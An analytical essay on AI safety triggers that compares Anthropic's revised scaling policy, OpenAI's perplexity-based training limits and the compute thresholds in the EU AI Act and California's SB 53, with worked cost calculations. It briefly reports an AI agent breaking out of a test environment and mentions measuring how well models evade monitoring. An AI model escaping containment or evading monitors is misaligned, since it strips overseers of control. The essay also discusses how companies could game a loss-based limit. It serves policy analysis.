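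These figures leave out false alarms, in which the trigger goes off and society pays 10 for controls, but transformative AI doesn't arrive. If the chance of a false alarm is 20 per cent when transformative AI isn't coming, the average cost of the trigger rises by 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4, to 8.2. The trigger then beats acting now only if the chance of a timely warning is above 60 per cent.

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer real arrivals but raises more false alarms. The table compares three trigger settings. Acting now always costs 10, and doing nothing costs 6, 12 and 16.8 in the last three columns.

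| Setting | Timely warning | False alarm | Cost if arrival is 15% likely | 30% likely | 42% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% | **5.7** | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 6.1 | **8.2** | 9.9 |
| Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 8.0 | 9.0 | **9.7** |

Each of these three credences favours a different trigger level. People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can therefore agree to have a trigger and still argue about what that level should be.

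### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

Under the policy, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's record and judged that the cost had been reasonable and that the policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

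On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

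Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments moved slowly. It doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Whether this is right depends on how much the careful company's presence restrains the others. Suppose four companies each add 5 points to the risk of catastrophe, and a pause by Anthropic would remove its own 5. Total risk would rise by 1 point if the pause made each of the other three 2 points more dangerous, but fall by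 2 if it made each only 1 point more dangerous. Anthropic does not estimate this effect, and acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is also when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest.

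Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to the LessWrong copy of the same piece.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change in a personal capacity. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have taken the policy for an unbreakable promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quotes Karnofsky's 2024 essay, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thinks it would be odd to read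 this as excluding cases where other companies don't delay. But Karnofsky also warned in that essay that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

The policy did include the escape clause, but a promise that lapses when competitors don't follow it gives little protection in a race. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* had argued from the start that voluntary policies could reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation.

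*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identifies a problem with the old arrangement too. Reaching a threshold was burdensome for Anthropic, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, and Anthropic may find it easier to be candid in them because bad news no longer forces it to stop.

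It can be hard to judge whether AI has reached a set level, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets two alternative tests: its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of progress has doubled and AI is a plausible cause. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also a doubling. But Anthropic's test uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so METR's estimate doesn't show that the company has reached the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

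### A limit based on perplexity

A shared limit could remove the competitive problem, since every company would stop at the same point. In November, OpenAI proposed basing one on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

loss = average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that came next),

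and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores. Companies measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities when prediction loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

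OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI also said that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. So a company can stop on its own after an alarming event, though OpenAI complained of the "real competitive cost".

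One advantage of perplexity as a trigger is that it has remained useful while many tests of AI have become too easy. It also reflects better training methods as well as larger computers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for setting limits.

Its main weakness is that it ignores what happens after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* give examples of how much this can add. The scores in the table come from an index that Anthropic built from many capability tests, and testing conditions varied.

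| Models | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | About the same | 127 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |

Mowshowitz points out that model loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, including its first models trained to reason at length.

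Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models, measures of how well they can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for several outside organisations to place evaluators inside the company to check figures like these.

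Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and another's into 1,950. If both predict the whole passage equally well and the first has a loss of 0.70 per token, the second's is 0.47. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit than OpenAI's in a naive comparison. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for it is easy. They are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the problem.

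Cheating is harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily worsen its score without losing much of the ability it cares about. For example, if the test used computer code, the company could leave similar code out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. He also objects that improvements in training methods accumulate while models are limited, so capabilities could jump when the limit ends.

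The measure could also give very little warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A company would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but only seven weeks at the new one. Capability scores have not sped up as much, so the danger may not be approaching seven times faster. Even so, a government that needed six months to respond would have to set its trigger at a loss well above 0.70.

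Lewis (2026, *General capability*) argues that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which each extra point means the same improvement. A commitment that takes effect at a set level can work without one, because officials only need to know whether a model has reached that level. They do need something like a scale to estimate how soon a model will reach it.

A limit also needs a condition for lifting it. Pachocki suggests lifting it once there is a better way to monitor how models reason, but Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will know soon. If that's right, companies that expect the limit to hold them back indefinitely have a strong incentive to block agreement on it or to push for one that is too high.

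### Computing thresholds in law

Lawmakers had already chosen a simpler trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this number before training starts, and it is harder to disguise than a test score. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer has to test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

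Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models took considerably fewer. The table shows how each law applies to models of different sizes.

| Operations used in training | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
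|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Systemic risk only if the European Commission designates the model | Not a frontier model |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition. The EU's presumption still covers any that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many fell below that range, but the Commission can also designate a model that used fewer than 10²⁵ operations because of its abilities or its number of users.

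SB 53's heaviest duties apply to a company as a whole. A developer that has trained even one frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it. A reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic must still publish and follow a framework, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a safety report before releasing each smaller model. A company that reached the same capabilities without ever training a model above 10²⁶ operations would have neither duty.

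Better methods will weaken both thresholds. If the number of operations needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold as well as California's. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. In California, a state department has to recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature decides. Lower thresholds would catch more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones, the false alarms in the earlier example.

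backslashN worries most about treaties. Some plans for an international agreement assume that inspectors could watch every group of computers large enough to train a dangerous model. The fewer operations such a model takes, the more places inspectors have to watch.

### Making a trigger more reliable

A trigger protects people only if the measure detects the danger, the warning leaves enough time, somebody can carry out the controls, and those who made the commitment keep it. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance of going right, given that the others do, the chance that all four do is

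0.8⁴ = 0.41, or 41 per cent.

That is below the 44 per cent the trigger needs in the worked example, even without false alarms. The trigger would cost 10.3 on average, slightly more than acting now. Each condition would need about an 82 per cent chance of being met for the trigger to break even.

Using several measures makes it less likely that all of them miss the danger. If two independent measures each detect it 80 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 96 per cent of the time. But if each has a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 36 per cent. A sensible compromise is to let any one measure trigger an investigation, and to impose the expensive controls only if the investigation confirms the danger. The investigation takes time, so the measure that triggers it has to give early warning.

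A commitment is hardest to keep when a company pays for the controls but others would bear most of the harm. Suppose the controls cost a company 10, and it would suffer only a fifth of the 40 in damage, or 8. It saves 2 by breaking its promise, even if it is sure the danger is real. A penalty of 3 would make keeping the promise cheaper. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The minimum standards due under the White House accord could help make commitments more uniform, but the accord is also voluntary.

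Some preparation takes too long to leave until the trigger goes off. Inspectors need training, and secure data centres can take years to build. Suppose these account for 2 of the 10 that full controls cost, and that paying for them now raises the chance that everything works from 41 to 70 per cent. The plan then costs

2 + 2 + 0.3 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 40) = 9.3,

which is less than either acting now or leaving all the controls until the warning.
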